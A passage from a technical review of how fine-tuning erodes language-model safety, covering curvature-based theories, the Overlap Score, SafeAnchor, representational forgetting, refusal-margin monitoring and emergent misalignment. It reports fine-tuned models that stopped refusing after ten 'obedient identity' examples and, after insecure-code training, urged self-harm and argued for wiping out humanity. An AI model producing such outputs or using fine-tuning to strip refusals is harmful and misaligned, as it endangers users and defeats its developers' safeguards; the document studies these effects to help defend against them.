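The safety loss is about half the square of this quantity. Once its $t^2$ term dominates, the loss grows as $\gamma^2t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

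Training can start out avoiding a safety direction and later move along it, even in a model with only two weights. Let the safety loss be $50w_1^2$ and the new task's loss be $-w_2-w_1w_2$, with both weights starting at zero. The new task's first gradient is (0, −1), so the first step changes only $w_2$. Once $w_2$ is positive, raising $w_1$ also reduces the new task's loss, so training raises $w_1$ too. Near the start, $w_2\approx t$ and $w_1\approx t^2/2$, where $t$ is training time, so the safety loss is about $12.5t^4$. It is 0.00125 at $t=0.1$ and 0.020 at $t=0.2$.

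If the first step had moved $w_1$ by 1% as much as $w_2$, that initial overlap would contribute more to $w_1$ than the bend until $t=0.02$. The $t^4$ law therefore applies only once the bend contributes more than the initial overlap, and only while the expansion still holds.

### Where the proof falls short

Springer and colleagues describe the damage as inevitable under their condition, but their proof allows an error of order $t^3$ in the safety loss. For small $t$, that error is larger than the $t^4$ term it is supposed to leave intact.

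The error matters because the safe region can also bend. Changing the safety loss in the example to $50(w_1-w_2^2/2)^2$ leaves its curvature at the starting point the same, so all three properties still hold. But the weights with zero safety loss now lie on a parabola, and the path of training almost follows it. The table gives the safety loss at $t=0.2$ and includes a new task with loss $-w_2$, which produces a straight path.

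| Safety loss | Straight path, no coupling | Bending path, with coupling |
|---|---|---|
| $50w_1^2$ | 0 | 0.020 |
| $50(w_1-w_2^2/2)^2$ | 0.020 | 0.000002 |

Coupling is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for $t^4$ growth. The damage depends on whether the path and the safe region bend differently.

An appendix to the paper lets the safety directions rotate during training. The rotation subtracts a term $\rho t^2$ from the drift of $\gamma t^2/2$, and the $t^4$ result then requires $\gamma$ to be large enough compared with $\rho$. This term is of the same order as the drift and could cancel it, although the main text describes such effects as constant-factor and lower-order corrections. An exact cancellation would be a coincidence, so $t^4$ is still a reasonable guess when the initial overlap is zero, but a measured $\gamma$ alone wouldn't be enough to predict the size of the damage.

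The theory also assumes that the aligned model already gives its answers exactly the ideal probabilities on each safety skill. A second appendix relaxes this assumption, but the weaker version still implies that no small update can improve safety to first order. Yet some benign training does improve safety, as training on the lowest-scoring Alpaca examples did for Llama 3.1 in the layer-aware study.

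Initial orthogonality may be uncommon too. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning pulls a model back towards behaviour from earlier, larger phases of training. The cosine between the change in activations and a "reversion direction" defined by that history was already 0.429 after the first update and rose to 0.647 by step 20. The share of the change's squared length along this direction therefore grew from about 18% to about 42%. Blocking movement along the direction reduced harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task.

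The rising cosine fits a path that turns, but the large value at the first step doesn't fit one that starts out orthogonal. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the reversion direction is in activation space and the paper doesn't claim that it is the only safety direction. Substantial overlap at the first step would help the developer, because a measurement could detect it early in training.

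Springer and colleagues do not test the $t^4$ law. Their experiments, including those in the appendices, measure harm only after fine-tuning, and none estimates $\gamma$. They argue that the law explains why refusals collapsed so quickly in other work, sometimes within five gradient steps. That is weak support, because $t^4$ growth starts more slowly than the $t^2$ growth that immediate overlap would cause, and because refusal counts can jump suddenly even when the underlying loss rises smoothly.

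### The Overlap Score on seven datasets

The experiments test two other claims: that the Fisher matrix for safe replies has only a few steep directions, and that updates which overlap with them do more harm. Springer and colleagues computed the gradient $s_i$ of the log-probability of each of 100 safe replies and compressed it to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix with a random projection $R$. They then calculated an Overlap Score from the weight change $\Delta$ after fine-tuning:

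$$\mathrm{OS}=(R\Delta)^\top F\,(R\Delta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Rs_i\cdot R\Delta\big)^2$$

The score is the average squared change in the log-probability of a safe reply, as predicted by a linear model. Because the change is squared, an update that makes safe replies less likely gets the same score as the exact opposite update, which makes them more likely.

The eigenvalues of $F$ fell sharply in every layer. Part of this drop is automatic, because a matrix built from 100 replies can have at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues out of 4,096. In a better control, Guo, Wu and Yiu found a sharp drop for safety examples but a nearly flat spectrum for a random subset of training data.

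Springer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B on seven datasets, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. They call three of the datasets benign: SAMSum, 100 random examples from Alpaca and 100 random examples from GSM8K. They call three more "seemingly benign": risky financial advice, bad medical advice and the 100 Alpaca examples that He and colleagues had selected by gradient matching. The seventh contained 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' replies to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5 (most harmful).

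| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3, full | Llama 3.2, full | Qwen3, LoRA | Llama 3.2, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| SAMSum | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K, random | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, selected | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
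| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

Harm wasn't inevitable here. With LoRA, training on SAMSum or GSM8K left Llama 3.2's score where it had been.

Under full fine-tuning, the Overlap Score was much lower for the benign datasets than for the harmful answers and the two sets of bad advice. The selected Alpaca examples did about as much damage as the bad advice, but their overlap was not noticeably higher than that of the benign data. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca examples may explain this.

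Springer and colleagues count GSM8K among the benign datasets with low overlap, yet full fine-tuning of Qwen3 on it raised the harmfulness score to 3.42, not far below the 3.78 for risky financial advice. Developers need to rank ordinary datasets by the damage they cause, but the Overlap Score seems better at recognising bad data.

Noise could also make the score reflect the size of the update. Compressing two vectors to 4,096 numbers adds an error of about 0.016 to their cosine. If the true cosine between $s_i$ and $\Delta$ is much smaller than that, the squared term is mostly $\lVert s_i\rVert^2\lVert\Delta\rVert^2/4096$, which doesn't depend on their directions. Springer and colleagues don't compare the score with update size, so the separation might come partly from larger updates.

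With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harm. The paper offers two untested explanations. One is that LoRA introduces "intruder dimensions", new leading directions in the weights that make overlap with the original Fisher matrix less reliable. The other is that LoRA's restricted updates strengthen the coupling, which the score leaves out.

### Turning the score into a forecast

The Overlap Score can only be computed after fine-tuning, because its formula includes the final weight change. Springer and colleagues nevertheless present it as a way to assess risk in advance, using only the fine-tuning data and a precomputed Fisher matrix.

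A forecast would replace $\Delta$ with a prediction of it. The first gradient alone won't do, because under the Alignment Instability Condition it has almost no overlap with the safety directions. The prediction has to include the bend:

$$\text{forecast}(t)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(s_i\cdot\big(-t\,g+\tfrac{t^2}{2}a\big)\Big)^2,\qquad a=\nabla g\,g\approx\frac{g(\theta^*+hg)-g(\theta^*)}{h}$$

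for a small number $h$. Springer and colleagues call the curvature calculation computationally prohibitive, but $a$ doesn't require the full Hessian. Two gradients on the same fine-tuning examples are enough for an estimate.

The developer could compute this forecast for several datasets, then fine-tune on each and check whether the forecast ranks the damage better than update size does. The forecast would still miss any bend in the safe region. To account for a bend, the developer could move a copy of the weights to the predicted point and measure the loss on refusals there. But a few real training steps would take little more compute and follow the true path, so measuring the loss after those steps might well be better.

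### A boundary around the aligned model

Batra, Karuturi and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, use the same quadratic formula to define which updates are safe. For a total weight change $\delta$ and an acceptable loss of alignment $\epsilon$, the safe region is

$$\mathcal S_\epsilon=\{\delta:\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta\le\epsilon\}$$

This boundary is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions where refusals are sensitive and long where they aren't. With $\epsilon=0.005$, an update can have length at most 0.01 along a direction with curvature 100, and at most 1 along a direction with curvature 0.01. The boundary applies to the whole distance moved, unlike a check on the first gradient, so a developer who monitored it during training would notice if the path turned towards directions with high curvature.

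Across 30 tasks on Llama 3 8B, predicted and actual loss of alignment agreed with an $R^2$ of 0.991. This is much stronger evidence than there is for the Overlap Score, but the formula again takes the weight change as an input. The formula is also nearly an identity for small updates, just as Störk's formula is exact when the features are frozen, so the high $R^2$ shows only that the quadratic approximation held for these updates.

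Batra and colleagues also derive the "alignment tax", the unavoidable loss in new-task performance from staying inside the ellipsoid. They use the same geometry in a method for removing knowledge from a model. This method removed the target knowledge, kept other knowledge and preserved alignment better than strong alternatives did.

Finally, they derive a quadratic law for a series of adaptations. In the simplest case, the same update $\delta$ is repeated $k$ times, so the total change is $k\delta$ and the damage is $k^2$ times that of a single update. This doesn't contradict the $t^4$ law, in which the overlap starts near zero and grows during a run. Both laws treat the safety directions as roughly fixed, but fine-tuning can change them. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning sharply increased the curvature for refusals in the final layer.

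### Updating the safety directions

Some defences project the safety directions out of every gradient. Springer and colleagues argue that this protects the model only temporarily unless the projection tracks the directions as they change.

Their main theorem describes training without projection, so it doesn't establish this. If no step has a component in a fixed subspace, the sum of the steps has none either, however much the path bends. In the two-weight example, projection would hold $w_1$ at zero and prevent all the damage to the original safety loss. Projection would fail for the curved loss, where $w_1$ has to change along with $w_2$ for the model to stay safe. The case for updating the directions therefore depends on how much they turn.

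SafeAnchor updates the safety directions between training runs. It uses 500 safety examples to find the steep directions, then removes them from the new task's gradients, relaxing the restriction in layers that matter less to safety. It also penalises changes to the model's answers on the safety examples. After training on each new domain, it recomputes the directions and merges them with the old ones. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5%, it briefly trains on safety data again.

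Guo, Wu and Yiu trained Llama 2 7B Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. Their safety score is the average of the refusal rate on harmful requests, a truthfulness score and a score for lack of bias.

| Method | Safety score | Score on the new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| 10% safety data mixed in | 64.8 | 60.9 |
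| SafeGrad | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor with fixed directions | 80.1 | 61.0 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor with fixed directions achieved 88% of the full method's improvement over plain LoRA, and updating the directions added another 5.1 points. SafeAnchor's penalty and extra safety training also contributed to the 88%, but the fixed directions were evidently still useful after three domains.

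Some defences may only slow training down. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* found that many methods for stabilising narrow fine-tuning mainly change how fast a model moves along the same trade-off curve between new learning and lost general ability. Slower training is unlikely to explain SafeAnchor's results, since SafeAnchor learned the new domains almost as well as plain LoRA.

The safety directions turned slowly. The average cosine between the directions before and after training on a domain was 0.87 to 0.91, and the average between the first and last sets was 0.82, compared with 0.006 for random subspaces. A cosine of 0.82 leaves about a third of a direction's squared length outside the original one. The true rotation may also be larger, because each merge carries some of the old directions forward. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Curvature-Aware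 Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that the shape of the loss on harmful content survives fine-tuning, which would help explain why old measurements remain useful.

SafeAnchor did not stop the decline completely. Safety fell by about two points per domain and reached 81.6 after two further domains, finance and science, compared with 24.9 for plain LoRA. Both rotation during each run and the optimiser could explain some of the decline. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately, so a gradient with no component along the safety directions can still produce a step that has one.

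The decline under plain LoRA doesn't look much like either power law. Safety had fallen by 13.1 points after one domain, 29.9 after two and 47.8 after three, so the later totals were 2.3 and 3.6 times the first. A quadratic law would give factors of 4 and 9. The comparison is rough, though, because the domains differ and the laws describe a loss, whereas this score combines three tests and has a floor.

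In a single run on the medical notes, SafeAnchor would use the directions measured on the starting model throughout. These fixed directions would probably still help, since the safety score after the medical stage alone was 89.8, compared with 78.3 for plain LoRA. Tracking changes within a run is possible in principle, as GEM already recomputes its old-task gradients at every step. Recomputing SafeAnchor's directions took about 12 minutes and training took about two hours per domain, so ten updates during a run would roughly double the total time.

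## Whether a lost capability is erased or no longer expressed

Tracking the safety directions during training helps only if the loss of refusals changes the model's representations along them. A model could still represent a request as harmful but stop refusing it. Its representations would then look almost the same before and after fine-tuning, even though its behaviour had changed drastically.

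Suppose a model refuses a request $x$ whenever $w\cdot h(x)$, a weighted sum of its last-layer activations, is positive. For three harmful requests, the sums are 2, 3 and 4. Fine-tuning then adds the same vector $c$ to every activation, with $w\cdot c=-5$, so the sums become −3, −2 and −1 and the model refuses none of the requests. CKA subtracts the average activation before comparing, so its score is still exactly 1. Subtracting $c$ would restore every refusal, but no such correction would work if fine-tuning had instead made the activations for harmful and harmless requests alike. A measure of representational change can detect this second kind of loss but can miss the first entirely.

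### Probes and relearning tests

The usual test for surviving knowledge is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's frozen activations. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, measured forgetting as the drop in accuracy from a probe trained before the new task to one trained after it. They repeated the experiment in which Ramasesh and colleagues trained image classifiers on one half of CIFAR-10 and then on the other. The CKA values in the table come from the original experiment.

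| Part of the network | Probe before | Probe after | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, second-highest block | 80.1% | 79.0% | 0.31 |
| ResNet, highest block | 85.8% | 80.1% | 0.22 |
| VGG, second-highest block | 78.6% | 75.7% | 0.85 |
| VGG, highest block | 81.5% | 75.5% | 0.66 |

The highest blocks of the two networks lost about the same amount of information, but their CKA scores were 0.22 and 0.66. The second-highest ResNet block lost about one percentage point with a CKA of only 0.31. Judging by the low score would therefore overstate the loss, and a high score can also occur when information has been lost.

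Over a sequence of ten CIFAR-100 tasks, a network's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, but a probe still reached 64.8%. Making the network four times as wide raised the probe's accuracy to 70.5% but hardly changed the network's own final accuracy (21.2%), which alone would not have shown the benefit.

A probe can also succeed because it learns the task itself, so Ramasesh and colleagues compared their probes with probes on an untrained network. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites a similar warning by van de Ven and colleagues, and adds a test that resets the classifier and measures how much performance returns. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), several methods for making an image classifier forget a class reduced its accuracy on that class to zero, yet probes could still recognise the class. The same caution applies to this result. *Measuring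 Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) states that the field has no well-established definition of representation forgetting.

Relearning gives stronger evidence if the test covers facts that the retraining leaves out. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, trained a language model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They took copies of the model from different points in the new training, retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and to 96% for the copy from the end. The retraining didn't contain the tested answers,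 so the model must have retained them. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of drop in accuracy spurious forgetting.

They found a similar pattern for safety. Training Llama 2 7B Chat on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity cut its refusals of harmful requests from 100% to zero, and training it on ten refusals brought them back to about 99%. Ten safety examples also restored refusals in the Llama and Qwen models that Guo, Chen and colleagues had damaged with 100 benign examples. This is weaker evidence than the biography results, because refusing is a single behaviour that a model might learn afresh from ten examples. The right comparison is a model with no earlier safety training that is trained on the same ten refusals.

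### A common shift that hides old facts

*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* gives a mechanism for this kind of loss. In its experiment, a small transformer first learned facts about two sets of invented people, A and B. The answers for A came from one half of the possible answers, and the answers for B came from the other half. The model then trained on new people whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly eroded. At the lowest point, the model recalled only 12% of A's facts, but it ranked the right answer first among the answers in A's half for 86% of all A's facts.

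In a simplified version of the model, the internal state $h_a$ for an old fact moves at a rate of roughly

$$\dot h_a\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\alpha$ is the overlap that all the prompts have in common and $\bar\delta$ is the average error signal from the new facts. This is again overlap multiplied by what the model still has to learn, except that only the part of the error common to the new facts matters. If their answers are spread over both halves, the errors largely cancel and the collapse disappears.

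The shift reverses because the network normalises its internal states to a fixed length. A large shared shift therefore leaves little room for the details that distinguish one new fact from another, so training shrinks it once the model has learned those details, and the old facts reappear.

In OLMo 2 1B, removing the strongest direction from each weight update largely eliminated the collapse, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Recall also recovered without this intervention when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when the subjects gave clues to their answers, as a product does to its manufacturer, because the shared shift then stayed useful. Even in that case, removing the strongest direction restored most of the old facts.

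The slow erosion is a separate problem from the collapse. Blocking the shared direction at every step in the simplified model prevented the collapse, but recall of the old facts after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block.

The experiments concern facts, so whether the same mechanism weakens refusals is an open question, but the developer with the medical notes could test it. Almost every training reply in the notes would answer the question rather than refuse. If the aligned model gives those replies low probability, the errors may add up to a common shift away from refusals, even though each note is harmless. To predict this shift, the developer could measure the average error and its effect on the refusal margin before training.

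### Fast suppression and slow drift

Hidden knowledge may degrade if training continues. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tracked the behaviour and representations of transformers trained on an artificial grammar.

Each sequence in the grammar starts as one symbol. Rules replace each symbol with a pair of symbols, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 tokens. Each level has 24 symbols, and each symbol has 6, 8 or 10 alternative expansions, which work like synonyms. After pretraining models with 12.6 million parameters, Luo and colleagues deleted half of the expansions for every symbol and continued training on sequences from the reduced grammar. The new data contained no new rules, so it didn't contradict what the models had learned.

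| Measurement | Early in fine-tuning | After far more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deleted rules in generated sequences | Falls from 50% to near zero | Stays low |
| Similarity between the representations of a deleted expansion and a kept one with the same meaning | Stays near 1 | Falls towards the value for different meanings |
| Loss when earlier tokens use deleted rules but the next token follows kept ones | Stays near the optimum | Rises |

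The model soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but it lost the ability to understand them only after orders of magnitude more training steps. This pattern held for all three grammar sizes, with four random seeds each.

The time needed to suppress a rule at level $\ell$ grew as $k^{\ell/2}$, where $k$ is the number of expansions kept per symbol. With three kept, each higher level took about 1.7 times as long as the one below, so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues explain this by the size of the first learning signal,

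$$p_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)-p_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)$$

which is the change in the probability of the next token $y$ after the context $x$. This change shrinks as $1/k^{\ell/2}$ when $k$ is much smaller than the original number of expansions. The argument is sound only for the bottom level. For the higher levels, a linear approximation of the network suppressed the rules more slowly than the real network did.

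The slow loss of representations has a different cause from suppression. Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. After $t$ steps, a weight has moved about $\eta t$ if the steps all point the same way, but only about $\eta\sqrt t$ if their signs are random. The time to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to $1/\eta$ for a steady push and $1/\eta^2$ for random drift. Suppression time scaled as $1/\eta$, and the time to lose representations scaled as $1/\eta^2$. Over the tenfold range of learning rates that Luo and colleagues tested, suppression took about 10 times longer at the lowest rate than at the highest, and representation loss took about 100 times longer.

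When they also changed the loss to ignore any token that was already very improbable, generation of the deleted rules stopped falling, but the representations decayed exactly as before. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented this decay without affecting suppression. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, could make the representations decay sooner.

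If random drift causes the lasting damage, overlap between the old and new tasks should predict it poorly. Any training with similar noise would cause much of the same damage, so the learning rate and number of steps would predict it better. The fast suppression, however, depends on the new data because it follows the difference between the old and new probabilities. Interference would then consist mostly of this suppression, which leaves the representations intact.

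### How long the knowledge survives in real text

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model, pretraining it on passages that mixed English and French sentences and then fine-tuning it on English alone. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, and its representations of French started to deteriorate after about step 100. When retrained on both languages from its step-100 checkpoint, it recovered its French almost immediately. From checkpoints at step 1,000 or later, recovery took nearly as long as it took a model that had never seen French to learn it. English and Turkish gave similar results.

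The gap between the two stages was much shorter here than in the grammar. At 64 sequences of 512 tokens per step, 100 steps cover about 3.3 million tokens, and a collection of medical notes could easily contain more. But the model was small, and each language pair had only one fine-tuning seed in each direction. When Luo and colleagues restricted the formatting of code written by Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, the two stages separated only in limited cases.

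Relearning time also reflects both erasure and suppression, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the representations are gone. In the grammar, relearning time increased even though probes could still decode the deleted rules almost perfectly, because longer fine-tuning had made those rules less and less probable. At the bottom level, undoing the suppression always took longer than learning the rules from scratch.

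### Whether the old functions survive

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain and colleagues (2023) found evidence that fine-tuning adds small changes on top of old abilities. They studied a transformer compiled from explicit rules by a program called Tracr, so they knew how it solved its original task. Fine-tuning on data with a misleading shortcut added a "wrapper", which they removed by pruning a few weights. They also checked that the pruned model still predicted several different answers, since a model stuck on one answer could have appeared to improve. However, models compiled from rules are tidier than trained ones, so a wrapper in a large language model may be harder to isolate.

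Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for surviving functions in four Llama and Mistral chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. A function vector summarizes the task that a model infers from examples in its prompt. To find it, they shuffled the answers in those examples, replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average on correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. They then summed the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effect to get the function vector.

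Jiang and colleagues report that similarity between function vectors tracks forgetting much better than similarity between final-layer features does. They conclude that training shifts which functions a model tends to activate but leaves the old functions largely in place. A training penalty that keeps the vectors stable also reduced forgetting. Some scores recovered without any old data. For example, Llama 2 7B's score on an object-counting test fell to 67% of its original value during a sequence of new tasks, then rose to 122% two tasks later.

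In all 12 combinations of model and task sequence in their main comparison, average performance on general tests fell further after fine-tuning when the prompt included five worked examples than when it included none. For Llama 2 7B trained on classification tasks, the average fell by 19.6 points with examples and 4.5 without. This is a difficulty for the claim that the old functions were intact but inactive, because examples should then help to activate them. Fine-tuning may have damaged the ability to use examples rather than the functions themselves, but we can't tell which from the scores.

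### Representations that narrow with every stage

*Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence that ordinary fine-tuning changes representations substantially. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and TinyLlama-1.1B through several stages in different orders, mostly with LoRA, and checked their results on other models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. After each stage, they ran the same 12,000 texts through the model.

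Their main measure is the effective rank of the activations, divided by the number of dimensions $d$. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, then

$$\text{effective rank}=\frac1d\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big)$$

This measure is 1 if the variance is spread evenly across all $d$ dimensions and $1/d$ if it all lies along one direction. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B after each training stage. The last column gives the model's score after a small, fixed amount of training on a new task.

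| Stage | Effective rank | CKA with the start | LoRA overlap | New-task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.74 | 1.00 | – | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 64.9 |
| Safety | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 60.7 |
| Short general refresh | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 65.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that narrower representations make later learning harder. But across the first five rows, the number of completed stages correlates with the new-task score about as strongly as effective rank does, with an absolute correlation of 0.99 for both. The refresh is more convincing evidence because it raised both the rank and the score even though it was an additional stage. However, it also trained the model on general data, which could have helped with the new task directly. Liu and colleagues describe a regression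 that controls for the amount of training, but they don't report its coefficients.

The results show that representations can change well before the long delays seen in the grammar. The last column measures how easily the model learns something new, so it doesn't show that an old skill has disappeared. The highest ResNet block lost only six points of probe accuracy at a CKA of 0.22, so a model at a CKA of 0.72 could keep nearly all the old information readable and still have more trouble learning something new.

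### What a monitor should read

The developer could track the refusal margin, which might work better than counting refusals. In a small preregistered experiment posted online in 2026, an independent researcher taught a small transformer an ordinary task and a refusal behaviour, then fine-tuned it on something unrelated. The margin started near 10 and declined smoothly in all three seeds, halving every 40 to 150 steps, but refusals stopped at steps 210, 2,000 and 300. As the margin approached zero, small differences between runs could greatly change when refusals stopped.

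The researcher's alarm, which combined readings from activations and gradients, went off at step 60 in every seed. That was early enough to warn that refusals would be lost, but too late for the ordinary task, where accuracy had dropped below 90% between steps 10 and 20. In a control with a separate vocabulary, the alarm also went off in two runs where the model never stopped refusing, although the margin had fallen by about a third.

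The alarm worked in all three runs, which would give a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 100% for its success rate if the runs were independent. They differed only by tiny numerical errors, so they provide even weaker evidence. An alarm set to go off at step 60 regardless of the readings would have done equally well on the refusals. The smooth decline of the margin is the more useful observation, and it would need to be replicated in larger models.

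The margin should cover the first few tokens of the reply. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that a model's alignment to a task is mostly confined to the first few tokens of its output. The developer could also record the average final-layer activation on harmful requests, just before the reply starts. Subtracting this average, as CKA does, would remove the shift that hid the old facts.

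The evidence on which layers are responsible is less consistent. In the small transformer with sets A and B, restoring the attention weights that write information into the network's running state removed 84% of the common shift, while restoring the weights that decide where attention goes removed 11%. In a version with MLP layers, those layers and the attention weights that write to the running state each accounted for nearly half of the shift. Zheng and colleagues instead traced the loss to the lowest layers, including the input embeddings. Freezing the bottom six layers of Llama 2 7B Chat during the identity training reduced harmful compliance from 99.8% to 1.2%, while freezing only three left it at 79.6%.

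These findings are compatible if changes start in the low layers and accumulate through the higher ones, as Zheng and colleagues propose. The last layer would then be a good place to detect the loss, even if the low layers are a better place to prevent it. Freezing layers also limits how much the model can change, so the success of freezing doesn't prove where the damage begins.

Slow erosion needs different measurements. The developer could fit a probe for harmful requests on the starting model and apply it unchanged at each checkpoint, then fit a new one if the first fails. If only the new probe works, the information has survived in a different form. Measuring how far the weights have moved from their starting values would help to track random drift. For the fast loss, when the developer measures matters more than which layer they choose. Accuracy on the biographies collapsed within 150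 steps and the bilingual model stopped writing French in fewer than 100, so monitoring that starts at the first saved checkpoint could miss the whole decline.

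## Whether the same geometry explains broad misalignment after narrow training

A fine-tuned model can keep refusing harmful requests while its answers to harmless questions become harmful, so monitoring the refusal margin could miss this change.

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*).

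The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives Betley and colleagues' figures as 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance. Fine-tuning on secure code did not cause this misalignment. Fine-tuning on the same insecure answers mostly did not cause it either when the user's request gave a legitimate reason for them, such as a security course. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result.

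Later studies produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. The medical result matters to the developer if some of the medical notes are wrong. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment in GPT-4o when 25% of its health training data was subtly incorrect, whereas with code, 75% of the data had to be incorrect.

### Eroded alignment or a strengthened trait

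Narrow training may cause emergent misalignment by eroding the model's earlier alignment, which would be interference, or by strengthening a general harmful trait the model already had, which would be generalization.

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a harmful tendency $p$ exceeds a restraint $a$ that alignment training added, and that it starts with $p=1$ and $a=5$. Narrow training might erode the restraint to $a=0$ or strengthen the tendency to $p=6$. In both cases $p$ exceeds $a$ by 1, so the behaviour is the same. But a probe that checks whether the restraint has survived would detect only the erosion.

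Overlap between the training data and other prompts could still help predict the damage, whichever explanation is right. In a simple example, a model's tendency to give bad advice is $f=g+nz$, where $z$ is 1 for medical questions and 0 for all others. The weight $g$ affects every question, $n$ affects only medical ones, and both start at zero. Training on bad medical advice until $f=1$ raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each. This also raises the tendency on all other questions to 0.5, even though the training included none of them and overwrote nothing. If the training data had also included good answers to other questions, $g$ would have ended at 0 and the model would have given bad advice only on medical questions.

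### The case for erosion

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning on insecure code lets the pretrained model's behaviour return. The study compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the pretrained model, the aligned model, and the aligned model after fine-tuning on insecure code. In one example, the pretrained and insecure-code models assigned similar probabilities to a wish to kill dangerous humans, while the aligned model assigned it a much lower probability.

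Giordani also compared gradients for the insecure and educational datasets in the aligned model. Gradients often pointed in similar directions within a dataset but were often perpendicular or opposed across datasets. Giordani concludes that the two framings push the model along different and possibly opposing paths, although both datasets contain identical answers.

The opposition may come from the calculation, because Giordani subtracted the mean gradient before computing the cosines. Two gradients of (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. If the mean covers both datasets, any consistent difference between them will look like opposition. Nadaf compared the two datasets without subtracting a mean, by measuring how the first training step on each changed a model's preference for misaligned answers.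 Across questions, the two datasets' effects correlated at 0.99, and the insecure framing's effect was only about 7% larger. The educational dataset is also not alignment training, so a conflict with its gradient wouldn't show a conflict with alignment.

Giordani's activation measurements are more relevant. Giordani defined an alignment direction as the average difference between the aligned and pretrained models' activations on insecure code. Along this direction, the model fine-tuned on insecure code stayed close to the aligned model in early layers but moved back towards the pretrained model in deeper ones. We would expect this pattern if fine-tuning eroded alignment, but measuring along one direction can't show how far the model also moved in others.

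Giordani then looked for the main directions in which alignment training had shifted the activations, separately for insecure code and toxic replies. The second direction for insecure code closely matched the first for toxic replies. A shared direction could explain how damage spreads from code to conversation. But instruction training might also shift harmless text along this direction, so the comparison needs a harmless dataset as a control.

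If fine-tuning only restored the pretrained model's behavior, the fine-tuned and pretrained models should give harmful answers to the same questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that allow this comparison for the model Giordani studied. A score of 100 means completely harmless.

| Question about | Pretrained | Aligned | After insecure code |
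|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling bored | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
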